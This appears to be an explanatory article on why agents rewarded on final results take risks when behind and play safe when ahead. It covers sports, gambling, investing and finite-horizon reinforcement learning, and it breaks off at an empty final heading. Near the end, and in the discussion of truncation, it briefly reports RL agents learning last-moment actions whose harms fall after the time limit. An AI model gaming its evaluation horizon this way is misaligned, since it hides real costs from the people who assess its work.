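# Why Agents Judged on the Final Result Gamble When Behind and Play Safe When Ahead

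## Being judged only on the final result: the terms needed

In decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue an objective, such as a person, a firm, a sports team or a computer program. Many agents are rewarded according to how things stand at a deadline. A football team wins or loses at the final whistle, and a fund manager's bonus may depend on the return for the calendar year. Such an agent often does best by taking risks when it is behind and time is short, and by avoiding them when it is ahead. This holds even for an agent with no fondness for risk, because it follows from how the reward depends on the final result.

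Suppose a football team is a goal down with a minute left and has just won a corner. The goalkeeper can stay in goal or run upfield to join the attack. In this invented example, the team has a 3% chance of scoring before the whistle and a 1% chance of conceding if the keeper stays, and a 6% chance of scoring and a 15% chance of conceding if the keeper goes. On average, staying improves the team's goal difference by 0.02 and going worsens it by 0.09. But losing by two goals is no worse for the team than losing by one, and going doubles its chance of a draw, so the keeper should go.

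The final whistle is the *horizon*, the fixed point at which the agent's run ends and its result counts. The team's *margin* is how far it is ahead of its target or rival, here minus one goal. The match is judged by a *terminal criterion*, which depends only on the team's situation at the horizon. *Variance* measures how widely an action's possible results spread around their average, and is calculated as the average squared distance from that average. *Volatility* is the square root of variance per unit of time. Over the last minute, the variance of the goal difference is about 0.04 with the keeper in goal and 0.20 with the keeper upfield. A *gamble* is an action with higher variance than the alternative. It often has a lower average result too, as it does here.

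Ice hockey teams face much the same choice, and there are real figures for it. A team may at any time swap its goalkeeper for an extra attacker, which is called pulling the goalie. *Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) uses scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season. With both goalkeepers on the ice, each team had a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. Pulling the goalie raised a team's own chance to 1.18%, nearly double, and its opponent's to 2.58%, about four times as high. A team one goal down near the end should still do it, because the league gives no points for a defeat in normal time, however narrow.

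### States, policies and working backwards

The usual model for finding the best action at every score and time remaining is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards), describes it as a loop. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, then receives a numerical reward and a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore contain everything about the past that affects future states and rewards, which for a football team includes the score.

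A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls a problem finite-horizon when the length of the run is fixed and known. In such problems, the best action can change as time runs out, even if nothing else does. To allow for this, the policy can vary with time or, as *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) points out, the state can include the time.

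*Backward induction* finds the best policy by starting at the last step. No later decisions remain there, so the method compares the actions in each possible state and records the value of the best one. It then uses those values to calculate the value of each state one step earlier, and repeats this back to the first step.

A toy version of robot football from McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, is small enough to work by hand. In each time step the team chooses one of three plays. Balanced play gives each side a 5% chance of a goal. Offensive play gives the team 25% and its opponents 50%, and defensive play gives them 1% and 2%. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. With one step left, the plays have these average values:

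| Play | Average change in goal difference | Value when one goal behind | Value when level | Value when one goal ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Offensive | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Defensive | −0.01 | −0.99 | −0.01 | 0.98 |

Balanced play has the best average in goals whatever the score, but it is the best choice only when the teams are level. One step earlier, in a level game with two steps left, balanced play gives a 5% chance of a lead, worth 0.98 because the team will then defend, and a 5% chance of a deficit, worth −0.75 because it will then attack. The remaining 90% leaves the game level, worth 0. The total is 0.05 × 0.98 − 0.05 × 0.75, or about 0.01. Both sides are equally likely to score, so the team's small edge comes entirely from being free to change plays after a goal, which the opponents in this model cannot do.

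### Four objectives

McMillen and Veloso split the scoring into two stages. The agent collects points during the run, and at the horizon a function converts the total into the reward that counts. One can then change only the function, keeping the world the same, and see how the best action changes.

Suppose an agent has two options. The safe option always ends with 100 points. The gamble has a 30% chance of ending with 120 points and a 70% chance of ending with 80, for an average of 92.

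Under a *threshold objective*, the agent earns the same reward for any success and nothing for any failure. If success means reaching 110, the safe course is worth 0 and the gamble 0.3. If the target is 90, the safe course is worth 1 and the gamble is still worth 0.3. There are good reasons to set such objectives. In their chapter, Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because one rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them and lose the game.

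In a *tournament* the agent's reward depends on its *rank*, so its target depends on where its rivals finish. Suppose one rival will end on 105 and another on 95, and first place pays 10, second 4 and third nothing. The safe course takes second place and earns 4. The gamble wins 30% of the time and otherwise comes last, so it earns 3 on average, and the agent should play safe. If second place paid nothing, the safe course would earn nothing and the gamble would still average 3, so the agent should gamble. How much risk a contest encourages therefore depends a good deal on how it divides the prizes.

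An *option-like payoff* gives the agent a share of any gain above some level but no share of any loss below it. The name comes from the call option, a right to buy a stock at a fixed price, which the holder lets lapse if the market price ends up lower. An agent that keeps a fifth of everything above 100 earns nothing from the safe course and an average of 1.2 from the gamble, but the gamble leaves the owner of the 100 points an average of 9.2 worse off after the agent takes its share. The limit on the agent's own losses is known as limited liability. Asness and Brown compare a trailing hockey team to the holder of an option that is about to expire worthless. More volatility makes the option worth more, even if it somewhat lowers the average return, and the hockey coach can also raise the volatility at will.

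An option-like payoff resembles a threshold objective only when the agent is behind. An agent far above the line with an option-like payoff is indifferent to a fair bet, because its payoff rises and falls in proportion to the result. Under a threshold objective, the same agent has a reason to refuse any bet that could drop it below the line.

The simplest objective is a *sum of rewards cut off at the horizon*. Here the safe course scores 100 and the gamble 92, so the agent plays safe whether it is ahead or behind. Murphy's definition sets the return from the final step onwards to zero, which is correct if the task really ends there. If the world carries on, the definition leaves out real consequences, an omission called *truncation*. Suppose the gamble's loss of 20 only comes to light the day after the horizon. The gamble then scores either 120 or 100 at the horizon, for an average of 106,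 which beats the safe course. The agent has this incentive to gamble whether it is ahead or behind.

Real rules are seldom purely one type. Asness and Brown treat a hockey match as if only league points counted, but they note that the NHL's last tiebreaker is goal difference over the whole season, so losing by more goals can, on rare occasions, hurt a team's standing.

### What counts as being behind

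A scoreboard can be misleading about who is behind, for instance when a team's target is more than a win. In January 2026 the Portuguese club Benfica led Real Madrid 3–2 deep into stoppage time in the Champions League, European football's main club competition. UEFA's *Anatoliy Trubin's wonder goal* (2026) recounts that, because of results elsewhere, Benfica needed one more goal to stay in the competition. It had to finish in the top 24 of the table, according to AP's *Goalkeeper's stoppage-time header sends Benfica to Champions League last 16*, and was short on goal difference. Its margin was plus one against Madrid but minus one against the target it had to meet. The goalkeeper, Anatoliy Trubin, had been running down the clock on the grounds that "a win is a win". Then Benfica won a free kick, the coach waved Trubin forward, and he headed in the fourth goal.

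The current score also doesn't reflect what is likely to happen in the time remaining. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) defines the underdog as the team with the lower expected final score, whatever the score is now. In one of Skinner's basketball examples, a team that makes 50% of its two-point shots plays a team that makes 55%. With 50 possessions each still to play, the weaker team can expect 50 more points and its opponent 55. If the score is level, the weaker team is therefore five points behind in expected final score, and even with a lead of three it is two behind. With only ten possessions each to play, it can expect to lose just one point of ground, so a lead of three puts it two ahead.

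An agent is *behind* when it can expect to finish short of its target if it plays safe from now on, and *ahead* when it can expect to finish beyond it. Being behind or ahead is therefore a forecast that starts from the margin, which is the agent's current position. The forecast and the margin usually agree near the horizon, because little time remains for a difference in strength to change the margin. Early on they can easily disagree. For example, a weak team that protects a level score from the first minute should expect to lose.

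### Incentive and taste

An agent is *risk-neutral* when it cares only about the average of whatever it is maximising. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, that average is the probability of success. So a risk-neutral agent that needs 110 points takes the gamble with a 30% chance, because the alternative is certain failure. It would switch to a less risky option if that option had a 31% chance. Asness and Brown call pulling the goalie in hockey an insurance move, because it makes the number of goals more volatile but defeat less likely, and defeat is the risk the team should care about.

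People also gamble when the payoff gives them no reason to. For example, someone who is £100 down at a casino and chasing losses takes one last bet, with a 45% chance of winning £100 and a 55% chance of losing another £100. A risk-neutral person would go home, because the bet loses £10 on average and there is no extra reward for getting back to zero. Every pound won or lost counts the same.

The standard account of this behaviour is *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. People judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, often their starting position, and each further pound lost hurts a little less than the one before. Someone who is down will therefore often prefer a chance of recovering everything to a sure loss, while someone who is up will prefer to keep a sure gain. The pattern tends to reverse when probabilities are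 small, which helps explain why people buy lottery tickets. In a closely related account, breaking even has a special appeal, so a bet that offers a way back to zero attracts people who would otherwise refuse it.

Incentive and taste can look identical from outside, since both can produce boldness after losses and caution after gains. One way to tell them apart is to change the payment rule. If a team's reward began to depend on goal difference instead of wins, a coach who had been following the incentive would stop sending the goalkeeper forward, while a gambler with a taste for recovering losses would carry on under any rule. Another way is to check whether behaviour changes at the target set by the rules, which suggests an incentive, or at a reference point in the person's head, which suggests loss-chasing. This second test is less clear-cut because people can adopt the official target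 as their own reference point.

A person's taste for risk can also work against the incentive. Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid 'Sudden Death' Situations* describes people turning down a risk of immediate failure even when taking it would improve their odds of success. Hockey coaches may be an example. They have traditionally waited until about the last minute to pull the goalie, much later than is optimal in Asness and Brown's model. But Asness and Brown also relay another explanation, that coaches are not rewarded for winning. If so, a coach who waits may be responding sensibly to an objective that differs from the team's. An observer therefore has to know what a person's reward depends on before attributing their caution or daring to taste.

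## Why variance helps an agent that is behind and hurts one that is ahead

A threshold objective rewards an agent only for finishing on the right side of a cutoff, so the agent should compare actions by how likely each is to get it there. When the margin changes in many small random steps, a short formula gives that probability.

### The chance of finishing ahead

Suppose an agent has a margin of d, which is negative if it is behind, and t units of time left. Its action adds an average of m to the margin per unit of time, with a standard deviation, or volatility, of s. Averages add over time, so the expected final margin is d + mt. Variances also add if what happens in one stretch of time doesn't depend on what happened earlier, so the final margin has a variance of s²t. Its standard deviation, which measures how far it typically lands from its average, is therefore s√t. If the time left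 is four times as long, the average gain is four times as large but the standard deviation only doubles.

A total of many small independent steps approximately follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. Let Φ(z) stand for the probability that a normally distributed quantity comes out below the point z standard deviations above its average. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(−1) is 15.9%. The agent then finishes ahead with probability

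Φ((d + mt) / (s√t)).

Raising the volatility s with everything else fixed increases the denominator, which moves the fraction towards zero and the probability towards 50%. This helps the agent only if its expected final margin, d + mt, is negative, because its chance was then below 50%, and hurts it if the margin is positive, because its chance was above 50%.

For example, an agent with an expected final margin of −3 and four units of time left has a 6.7% chance of finishing ahead if volatility is 1, 22.7% if it is 2 and 44.0% if it is 10. With an expected final margin of +3, the chances are 93.3%, 77.3% and 56.0%. Higher volatility widens the bell curve, which makes very good and very bad results more likely. An agent that is behind needs a very good result, and a very bad one leaves it no worse off than the loss it was already heading for.

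The sign of d + mt can differ from the sign of d. For example, when Skinner's weaker basketball team leads by three with 50 possessions left, d is positive but d + mt is negative, so the team should welcome volatility.

Gambles often have a worse expected result than safe actions, so the agent has to weigh that disadvantage against the extra spread. For example, a safe action might have m = 0 and s = 1, and a gamble m = −0.25 and s = 2. If the agent must hold its choice to the end, the safe action succeeds with probability Φ(d/√t) and the gamble with probability Φ((d − 0.25t)/(2√t)). The gamble is better when (d − 0.25t)/2 is greater than d, which simplifies to d < −0.25t. The agent therefore has to be more than 4 behind with 16 units of time left, more than 1 behind with 4 units left, and more than 0.25 behind with 1 unit left.

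| Margin | Time left | Chance of finishing ahead, safe action | Chance of finishing ahead, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 16 | 22.7% | 19.1% |
| −3 | 12 | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| −3 | 4 | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| −3 | 1 | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| +3 | 4 | 93.3% | 69.1% |

The gamble doubles the volatility, so it is worth taking as long as it less than doubles the expected deficit. Over 16 units of time it loses 4 on average, which raises an expected deficit from 3 to 7, so the agent should play safe even though it is behind. Over four units it loses only 1, which raises the expected deficit from 3 to 4, so the agent should gamble. Over those four units, a gamble with the same volatility would be worth taking even if it lost 0.7 per unit of time instead of 0.25.

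An agent whose margin stays at −3 should therefore play safe until 12 units of time remain and gamble from then on.

### What switching adds

Most agents can change actions before the end. A football team that has sent its goalkeeper forward, for example, can call the goalkeeper back once it equalises. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Optimal State Equation for the Control of a Diffusion*, study an agent that can switch at any moment between two actions, each with its own average gain and volatility, to maximise its chance of finishing above a target. McNamara posed the problem in 1984. Biologists use it to model an animal choosing between two kinds of prey that differ in how much energy they yield per minute and how much that yield varies. The animal survives if its reserves are above a critical level when time runs out.

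The agent does best by using the more volatile action whenever its margin is below a certain line, and the less volatile one whenever it is above. For the safe action and gamble in the table, the line is d = −0.25t, the same as for an agent that could not switch. This line rises towards zero by 0.25 per unit of time, so relative to it the safe action loses 0.25 per unit of time and the gamble loses 0.5. The agent can choose by volatility alone because both actions lose the same amount per unit of volatility.

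Being able to switch improves the agent's chances but doesn't move the line. An agent that is 3 behind with four units of time left finishes ahead 23.8% of the time if it can switch, compared with 15.9% if it gambles throughout. With 16 units left, the same agent finishes ahead 36.1% of the time, compared with 22.7% if it plays safe throughout. It starts out playing safe and gambles only if it falls below the line. An agent 3 ahead with four units left gains less, going from 93.3% to 95.3%, because it seldom needs to switch.

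The effect is easiest to see when neither action produces a gain or loss on average. McNamara (1983), in *Optimal Control of the Diffusion Coefficient of a Simple Diffusion Process*, studied an agent that controls only the volatility of its position. According to *Last Minute Panic in Zero Sum Games* (Ankirchner, Blanchet-Scalliet and Kümmel, 2019), the agent may pick any volatility between a lower and an upper limit, and McNamara identified the rewards for which it should use the lowest volatility when its position is above zero and the highest when it is below.

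In a two-step example, an agent starts level and wins or loses one point on a coin toss. If it wins, it stops. If it loses, it bets two points on a second toss and ends up either one ahead or three behind. It finishes ahead three times out of four, although both bets are fair and its average final margin is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3, which is zero. Its losses are rarer but larger than its wins, and a threshold objective doesn't count the difference in size.

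Now suppose the margin moves continuously, with a volatility of 2 when the agent is behind and 1 when it is ahead. An agent that starts level and keeps either volatility throughout finishes ahead half the time, but one that switches between them in this way finishes ahead two thirds of the time.

Every movement is fair, so the expected final margin is still zero. The chance of finishing ahead times the average lead must therefore equal the chance of finishing behind times the average deficit. After the margin crosses zero for the last time, it stays on one side, where only one volatility acts on it. Volatility is twice as high when the agent is behind, so final deficits are distributed like final leads but are twice as large. If p is the chance of finishing ahead, then p × 1 = (1 − p) × 2, which gives p = 2/3. Over one unit of time, the average lead is 0.80 and the average deficit is 1.60.

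*Oscillating Brownian Motion* (Keilson and Wellner, 1978) derives the full distribution of the final position when volatility changes each time the process crosses zero. Brownian motion is the standard mathematical model of continuous random movement. In this version, the final position follows half of a normal curve on each side of zero, with the two halves stretched by different amounts. If the process starts at zero, its chance of ending above zero is the volatility below zero divided by the sum of the two volatilities, and it spends the same fraction of its time above zero on average. An agent with a volatility of 9 when behind and 1 when ahead would finish ahead 90% of the time, but its average defeat would be nine times as large as its average win.

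An agent that starts behind must draw level before it can finish ahead. Once it is level, its chance of finishing ahead is the same two-thirds, however much time is left. If it starts 3 behind with four units of time and a volatility of 2, it draws level at some point 45.3% of the time, so it finishes ahead 30.2% of the time. If it kept gambling after drawing level, its chance from that point would be only one half, and it would finish ahead 22.7% of the time.

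### Bold play

An older result, from Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage's 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, concerns a gambler with a target but no deadline. She makes a series of even-money bets and stops when she reaches the target or runs out of money. Under *bold play* she stakes everything she has each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Under *timid play* she stakes the same small amount each time. Dubins and Savage proved that if the odds are against her, no strategy gives a better chance of reaching the target than bold play. A later article by Siegrist, also titled *How to Gamble If You Must*, works through the mathematics.

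Suppose she has 10 units and wants 20, and bets on red at American roulette. The wheel has 38 pockets, of which 18 are red, so her chance of winning a bet, p, is 18/38 and her chance of losing it, q, is 20/38. A single bet of 10 units succeeds 47.4% of the time. If she bets one unit at a time, the chance of reaching a target of a units from a start of x is

((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1).

With x = 10 and a = 20, this comes to about 25.9%. Bets of two units raise it to 37.1% and bets of five units to 44.8%.

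The reason is that she loses an average of 2/38, or about 5.3%, of every unit she stakes. She always ends with either 20 units or nothing, so her chance of success is her average final fortune divided by 20. One bet of 10 units costs her 0.53 on average and leaves 9.47, which is 47.4% of 20. With one-unit bets, she plays about 92 times on average, which costs her 4.83 and leaves 5.17, or 25.9% of 20. She therefore does best by staking as little money in total as possible.

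Under bold play, the gambler stakes no more than she needs to reach the target, so with 15 units she stakes only five. If she loses, she has 10 left and stakes them all, so her overall chance of reaching the target is 47.4% plus 52.6% of 47.4%, or 72.3%. She should still bet, because under this objective finishing with 15 units is worth no more than finishing with none. Playing safe is certain to leave her short, so in the terms used earlier she is behind until she reaches the target and stops.

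In a fair game, she has a one-half chance of reaching 20 from 10 whatever the size of her bets. If the odds favour her, the advice reverses, and she should make small bets. With a 20/38 chance of winning each bet, she succeeds 52.6% of the time with a single bet of 10 units and 74.1% of the time with one-unit bets. Siegrist shows that she can get as close to certain success as she likes by making her bets small enough. A casino is in this position because the odds favour it and it takes a great many small bets.

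Siegrist also shows that bold play is only one of infinitely many equally good strategies in an unfair game, and some of the others call for smaller bets. With 12 units and a target of 20, a bold gambler stakes eight. She could instead treat the range from 10 to 20 as a smaller game and play boldly within it, staking two units at first, and stake all 10 only if she fell back to 10. Her chance of reaching 20 would be the same.

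Bold play remains best in an unfair game when playing time is limited. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* (1989) deals with a player whose position moves continuously and who wants to reach a goal before time runs out. The player does best by maximizing both the volatility s and the ratio m/s², where m is the average rate of gain, if it can do both at once. In an unfair game it can, by betting more. Doubling the stake doubles the average loss but quadruples the variance, so the ratio becomes less negative while the volatility rises.

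In a favourable game, the two aims conflict. Smaller stakes raise m/s² because they reduce the risk taken for a given average gain, but they also lower the volatility, so the player may run out of time before reaching the goal. The best bet size therefore depends on both the distance to the goal and the time left.

### Reaching a financial goal by a deadline

A stock with a higher expected return than a bank deposit is a favourable game of this kind. Kulldorff and Heath worked out in 1993 how to maximise the chance of reaching a given level of wealth by a fixed date with a single risky investment. *Reaching goals by a deadline* (Browne, 1999) extended the solution to several stocks.

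Suppose an investor has wealth x, needs b, and has t years left. The investor can trade at every moment and borrow without limit, and the interest rate is zero. If the stock has a volatility of s, the best amount to hold in it, as a multiple of the investor's wealth, is

φ(Φ⁻¹(x/b)) / ((x/b) × s√t).

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, converts the probability x/b into a number of standard deviations, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. For an investor halfway to the goal, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and φ(0) is 0.399. With a volatility of 0.2 and a year left, the stock holding is 0.399 / (0.5 × 0.2), or about four times the investor's wealth, so three quarters of the money in the stock is borrowed.

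| Wealth as a share of the goal | Holding with one year left | Holding with three months left | Holding with one week left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 times wealth | 8.0 | 28.8 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 1.95 | 7.0 |
| 99% | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.97 |

If an investor makes no progress, the holding doubles whenever the time left falls to a quarter of what it was. A gain reduces the holding, while a loss increases it relative to the investor's remaining wealth. The holding falls to zero once the investor is certain to reach the goal without it. If the deposit pays interest, this happens before wealth reaches the goal. At 4% a year with one year left, an investor with about 96% of the goal can reach it by putting everything on deposit.

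Browne compares the policy to a *digital option*, a contract that pays a fixed sum if the stock finishes above a set price on a set date, and nothing otherwise. With a single stock of constant volatility, the best policy is equivalent to buying this option and waiting. An investor who has 50 and needs 100 buys an option that costs 50 and pays 100. If the option pays, the investor reaches the goal exactly, with no money spent on overshooting it. If it doesn't, the investor loses everything, but a threshold objective counts that as no worse than finishing with 99.

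To see why this is the best purchase, suppose the investor could buy a separate claim on each possible final price of the stock, paying 100 if the stock ends there and nothing otherwise. A smaller payoff would be useless, and anything above 100 would be wasted. The investor should therefore use the 50 to buy the claims with the highest probability of paying out per unit spent. When the stock's expected return is above the interest rate, those are the claims on its highest final prices. Buying from the highest price down until the money runs out gives the investor a set of claims that together pay 100 whenever the stock finishes above a certain price, just as a digital option does.

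The formula for the holding does not contain the stock's expected return, so an investor who expects 15% a year should hold as much as one who expects 5%. This is because a trader can reproduce the option's payoff by continually adjusting a holding in the stock, and the table above lists the holdings required. The trading must produce 100 whenever the stock finishes above the set price and zero otherwise, however likely each outcome is. The holdings therefore depend on how much the stock's price fluctuates, but not on its average direction.

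A higher expected return does make the plan more likely to succeed. If an investor is halfway to the goal with a year left, and the investment has an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, the chance of success is Φ(0.08/0.2), or 65.5%. With an expected return barely above zero, the chance is close to 50%, about the same as putting everything on one fair even-money bet. In both cases, an investor who misses the goal ends with nothing.

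With several stocks, the investor effectively buys a digital option on the portfolio of them that maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. Expected returns matter here because they help determine the mix of stocks. Browne also solves the problem for an investor who wants to beat a benchmark that moves at random, as institutional money managers sometimes do.

### Limits of the model

The larger holdings in the table are not realistic. An investor who holds 28.8 times their wealth in a stock loses everything if its price drops by 3.5% before they can sell. The formula rules this out by assuming that prices never jump and that the investor can trade at every moment. It also assumes that the investor can borrow the money. Without borrowing, an investor who has half the goal and a week left still has a reason to gamble but has practically no chance of reaching it, since a stock with a volatility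 of 20% a year has a standard deviation of only about 2.8% over a week.

A limit on stakes can also change which gamble is best. If a casino caps bets at the target divided by a whole number, a gambler facing bad odds should still bet as boldly as the cap allows. But *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* (1972) proves that this strategy is not necessarily the best for certain other caps.

The normal distribution is a good approximation only when many small events are still to come. In the last minute of a football match, the margin will probably stay the same or change by one goal. A team then needs to know its probability of scoring, and the variance of the goal difference is a poor guide to that. For example, the risk of conceding adds to the variance but doesn't help a team that is a goal down.

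Variance is also a poor guide when a gamble is *skewed*, meaning that its possible gains and losses have different shapes. Take two invented bets with the same average, zero, and the same variance, 1. The long shot gains 3 points with a probability of 10% and otherwise loses a third of a point. The likely gain is its mirror image: it gains a third of a point with a probability of 90% and otherwise loses 3. An agent with one move left has these chances of finishing ahead:

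| Margin before the move | No bet | Long shot | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 behind | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 behind | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.2 ahead | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 ahead | 100% | 100% | 90% |

An agent far behind needs the long shot, while one only just behind should take the likely gain and accept a small risk of a heavy loss. The two bets have the same variance, but their chances of success differ by 80 percentage points. An agent that can switch between actions can also build a bet like the likely gain out of symmetrical ones. The coin-tossing agent did this when it turned two fair tosses into a 75% chance of winning by one and a 25% chance of losing by three.

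More variance can be useless to an agent that is behind. If the agent triples the stakes on the likely gain, the variance rises from 1 to 9, but the most it can win is only one point. An agent that is 2 points behind has no chance with that bet, but it has a 10% chance with the long shot, which has a ninth of the variance.

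## Computing the best action from the score and the clock

A football match has too few goals for the normal distribution to describe its last minutes well. A team may also have several plays to choose from, each with its own chances of scoring and conceding. Backward induction handles both complications exactly.

### Adding the score and the clock to the state

An agent that maximises a sum of rewards can ignore the points it already has, because its next action can't change them and every further point is worth the same. Under a threshold objective, the value of the next point depends on the total so far. A late goal is worth a lot to a team that is one behind and almost nothing to a team that is five behind. The best action also depends on how many steps remain, so McMillen and Veloso add both the total so far and the number of steps remaining to the state.

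Their *thresholded-rewards MDP* consists of an ordinary MDP, a number of steps h, and a function f that converts the final total of points (here, the goal difference) into the reward for a win, draw or loss. The algorithm converts this into a larger ordinary MDP whose states have the form (s, t, r), where s is a state of the original MDP, t is the number of steps left and r is the total so far.

1. Begin with the original starting state, h steps left and a total of zero.
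2. For every state with t steps left, list the states the agent could reach next. Each has t − 1 steps left and a total that includes the points just collected, and the probabilities are those of the original MDP. Repeat until no steps are left.
3. Give each state with no steps left a reward of f(r), and every other state a reward of zero.
4. Work backwards from the last step to find the best action in each state.

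Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R(s′) the points the agent collects on arriving there. The values are then

V(s, 0, r) = f(r)

V(s, t, r) = the maximum over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′, t − 1, r + R(s′)),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Because t falls by one at every step, the agent can never return to an earlier state, so the algorithm has to calculate each value only once.

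Suppose the original MDP has |S| states and |A| actions, and the agent can gain or lose at most m points in a step. The number of possible totals grows roughly in proportion to m times the number of steps played, so a run of h steps has on the order of |S|h²m expanded states. For each one, the algorithm tries |A| actions and sums over at most |S| next states. The total work is of order |A||S|²h²m, so a match twice as long takes about four times as much computation. The expanded state only needs to add the running total, because the reward depends only on the final total. Recording the whole history of play could make the problem exponentially larger.

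### Robot football worked backwards

In McMillen and Veloso's robot football, a team with one step left should attack if it is one goal behind, play balanced if it is level and defend if it is one goal ahead. These positions are worth −0.75, 0 and 0.98 respectively. A two-goal lead is already decisive at that point.

These results are enough to calculate the values with two steps left:

| Play now, with the best play to follow | One goal behind | Level | One goal ahead |
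|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | −0.7250 | 0.0115 | 0.9320 |
| Offensive | −0.6875 | −0.1300 | 0.4950 |
| Defensive | −0.7475 | −0.0052 | 0.9606 |

For example, a team that attacks when one goal behind has a 25% chance of equalizing, which is worth 0, and a 50% chance of falling two behind, which is worth −1. The other 25% of the time it stays one behind and attacks again, which is worth −0.75. The average value of attacking is therefore −0.5 − 0.1875, or −0.6875.

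The best play changes with the clock because the ratio of the gain from scoring to the loss from conceding changes. Moving from balanced to offensive play raises the chance of scoring by 20 percentage points and the chance of conceding by 45, so attacking is better when this ratio is above 2.25. For a team one goal behind with two steps left, scoring raises the value from −0.75 to 0 and conceding lowers it to −1, so the ratio is 3. When more time remains, conceding lowers the value by more because the team loses a realistic chance of recovering. The ratio is 2.28 with six steps left and 2.24 with seven, so the team should play balanced with seven steps left and attack with six. A team two goals behind should already be attacking with seven left.

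McMillen and Veloso solved the game for 120 steps. A team that always chooses balanced play wins 44.2% of the time, loses 44.2% and draws the rest, for a value of 0. The best policy wins about 50% of the time, loses 35% and draws 15%, for a value of 0.1457. It depends on the goal difference and the time left. The team attacks when it is well behind, defends when it is well ahead, and plays balanced when the score is close. As time runs out, smaller leads and deficits are enough to make it switch from balanced play. If the team is behind by more goals than there are steps left, its choice of play can no longer affect the result.

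The researchers then generated 5,000 random games of the same kind. For each play, they chose the opponents' chance of scoring at random between 0 and 50% and set the team's own chance at 90% to 100% of that, so the team was the weaker side whichever play it chose. Maximising the expected goal difference gave an average value of −0.0659, while maximising the expected result gave 0.1971, so a weaker team could win more often than it lost.

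Two features of these games favour the team. The plays can differ widely in volatility while all being close to fair, so the team loses little expected score by switching between them. The opponents also can't adapt, a limitation McMillen and Veloso acknowledge, so the figures describe what a team can gain against a fixed strategy.

Most of the benefit of using the score comes late in the game. On 60 of the random games, the exact solution had an average value of 0.1699 and needed 43,200 states. A simpler policy that maximised expected goals for the first 40 steps and considered the score only in the last 80 had a value of 0.1612 and needed 19,200 states. A policy that used the score throughout but could change plays only every 15 steps had a value of 0.0957.

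### Learning to use the clock

Backward induction requires knowing the probabilities in advance. A reinforcement-learning agent doesn't know them, so it must learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such an agent can learn to take more risk as time runs out.

In the Queue of Cars problem, the agent drives a car stuck behind slow traffic, nine slots from an exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, which has a 50% chance of moving it forward one slot, or try to overtake, which has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of a crash that ends the run. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. The car's position already records its progress, so the agent needs only the position and the time left to choose the best action.

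Assuming that the car stays where it is when it neither advances nor crashes, backward induction gives these chances of reaching the exit in time:

| Slots to the exit | Steps left | Stay in the queue now | Overtake now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 86.7% | 83.8% |
| 3 | 4 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 5 | 77.3% | 76.1% |

If the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, because a crash is no worse than arriving late. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue and overtake only if the queue doesn't move. This succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%. Overtaking at once succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88%, which is lower because a crash on the first step would rule out a second attempt.

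The last row is an exception to the rule that an agent should gamble when it expects to fall short by playing safe. The car needs to advance three slots in five steps, and the queue moves only 2.5 on average. The car should still stay in the queue for now, because it may advance far enough anyway, and if it doesn't, it can start overtaking later. Overtaking now risks a crash, which would remove that option.

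Pardo and colleagues trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common learning algorithm, and gave only some of them the remaining time as an input. Those agents learned to choose well for each combination of position and time left. The agents without the clock settled on worse strategies, which differed between training runs depending on the random starting point.

An agent that can't see the clock has to follow the same rule with one step left as with two, although the best actions differ. When it is one slot from the exit with two steps left, it succeeds 88% of the time if it always overtakes and 75% if it always queues. An agent that can see the clock succeeds 90% of the time. No amount of training removes this disadvantage, because the first agent's input doesn't include the number of steps left.

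Leaving out the clock also disrupts learning. Many algorithms estimate a position's value partly from their estimate for the next position. If a run sometimes continues from a position and sometimes ends there because time is up, an agent without the clock gets contradictory evidence about what looks like the same position, and it learns an average that is wrong in both cases. Pardo and colleagues call this *state-aliasing*. They demonstrate it on a small grid with two goals, where each move subtracts 1 from the reward and a run lasts at most three steps. The time-aware agent stays put if both goals are out of reach, while the other agent always heads for the nearest one and loses reward on moves that can't succeed.

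In some of their other tasks, time-aware agents learn last-moment actions whose bad consequences would come after the time limit. In one, for example, a simulated robot dives forward at the end of its run. Queue of Cars doesn't rely on that effect, because a crash ends the run and leaves the agent with nothing.

### Pulling the goalie

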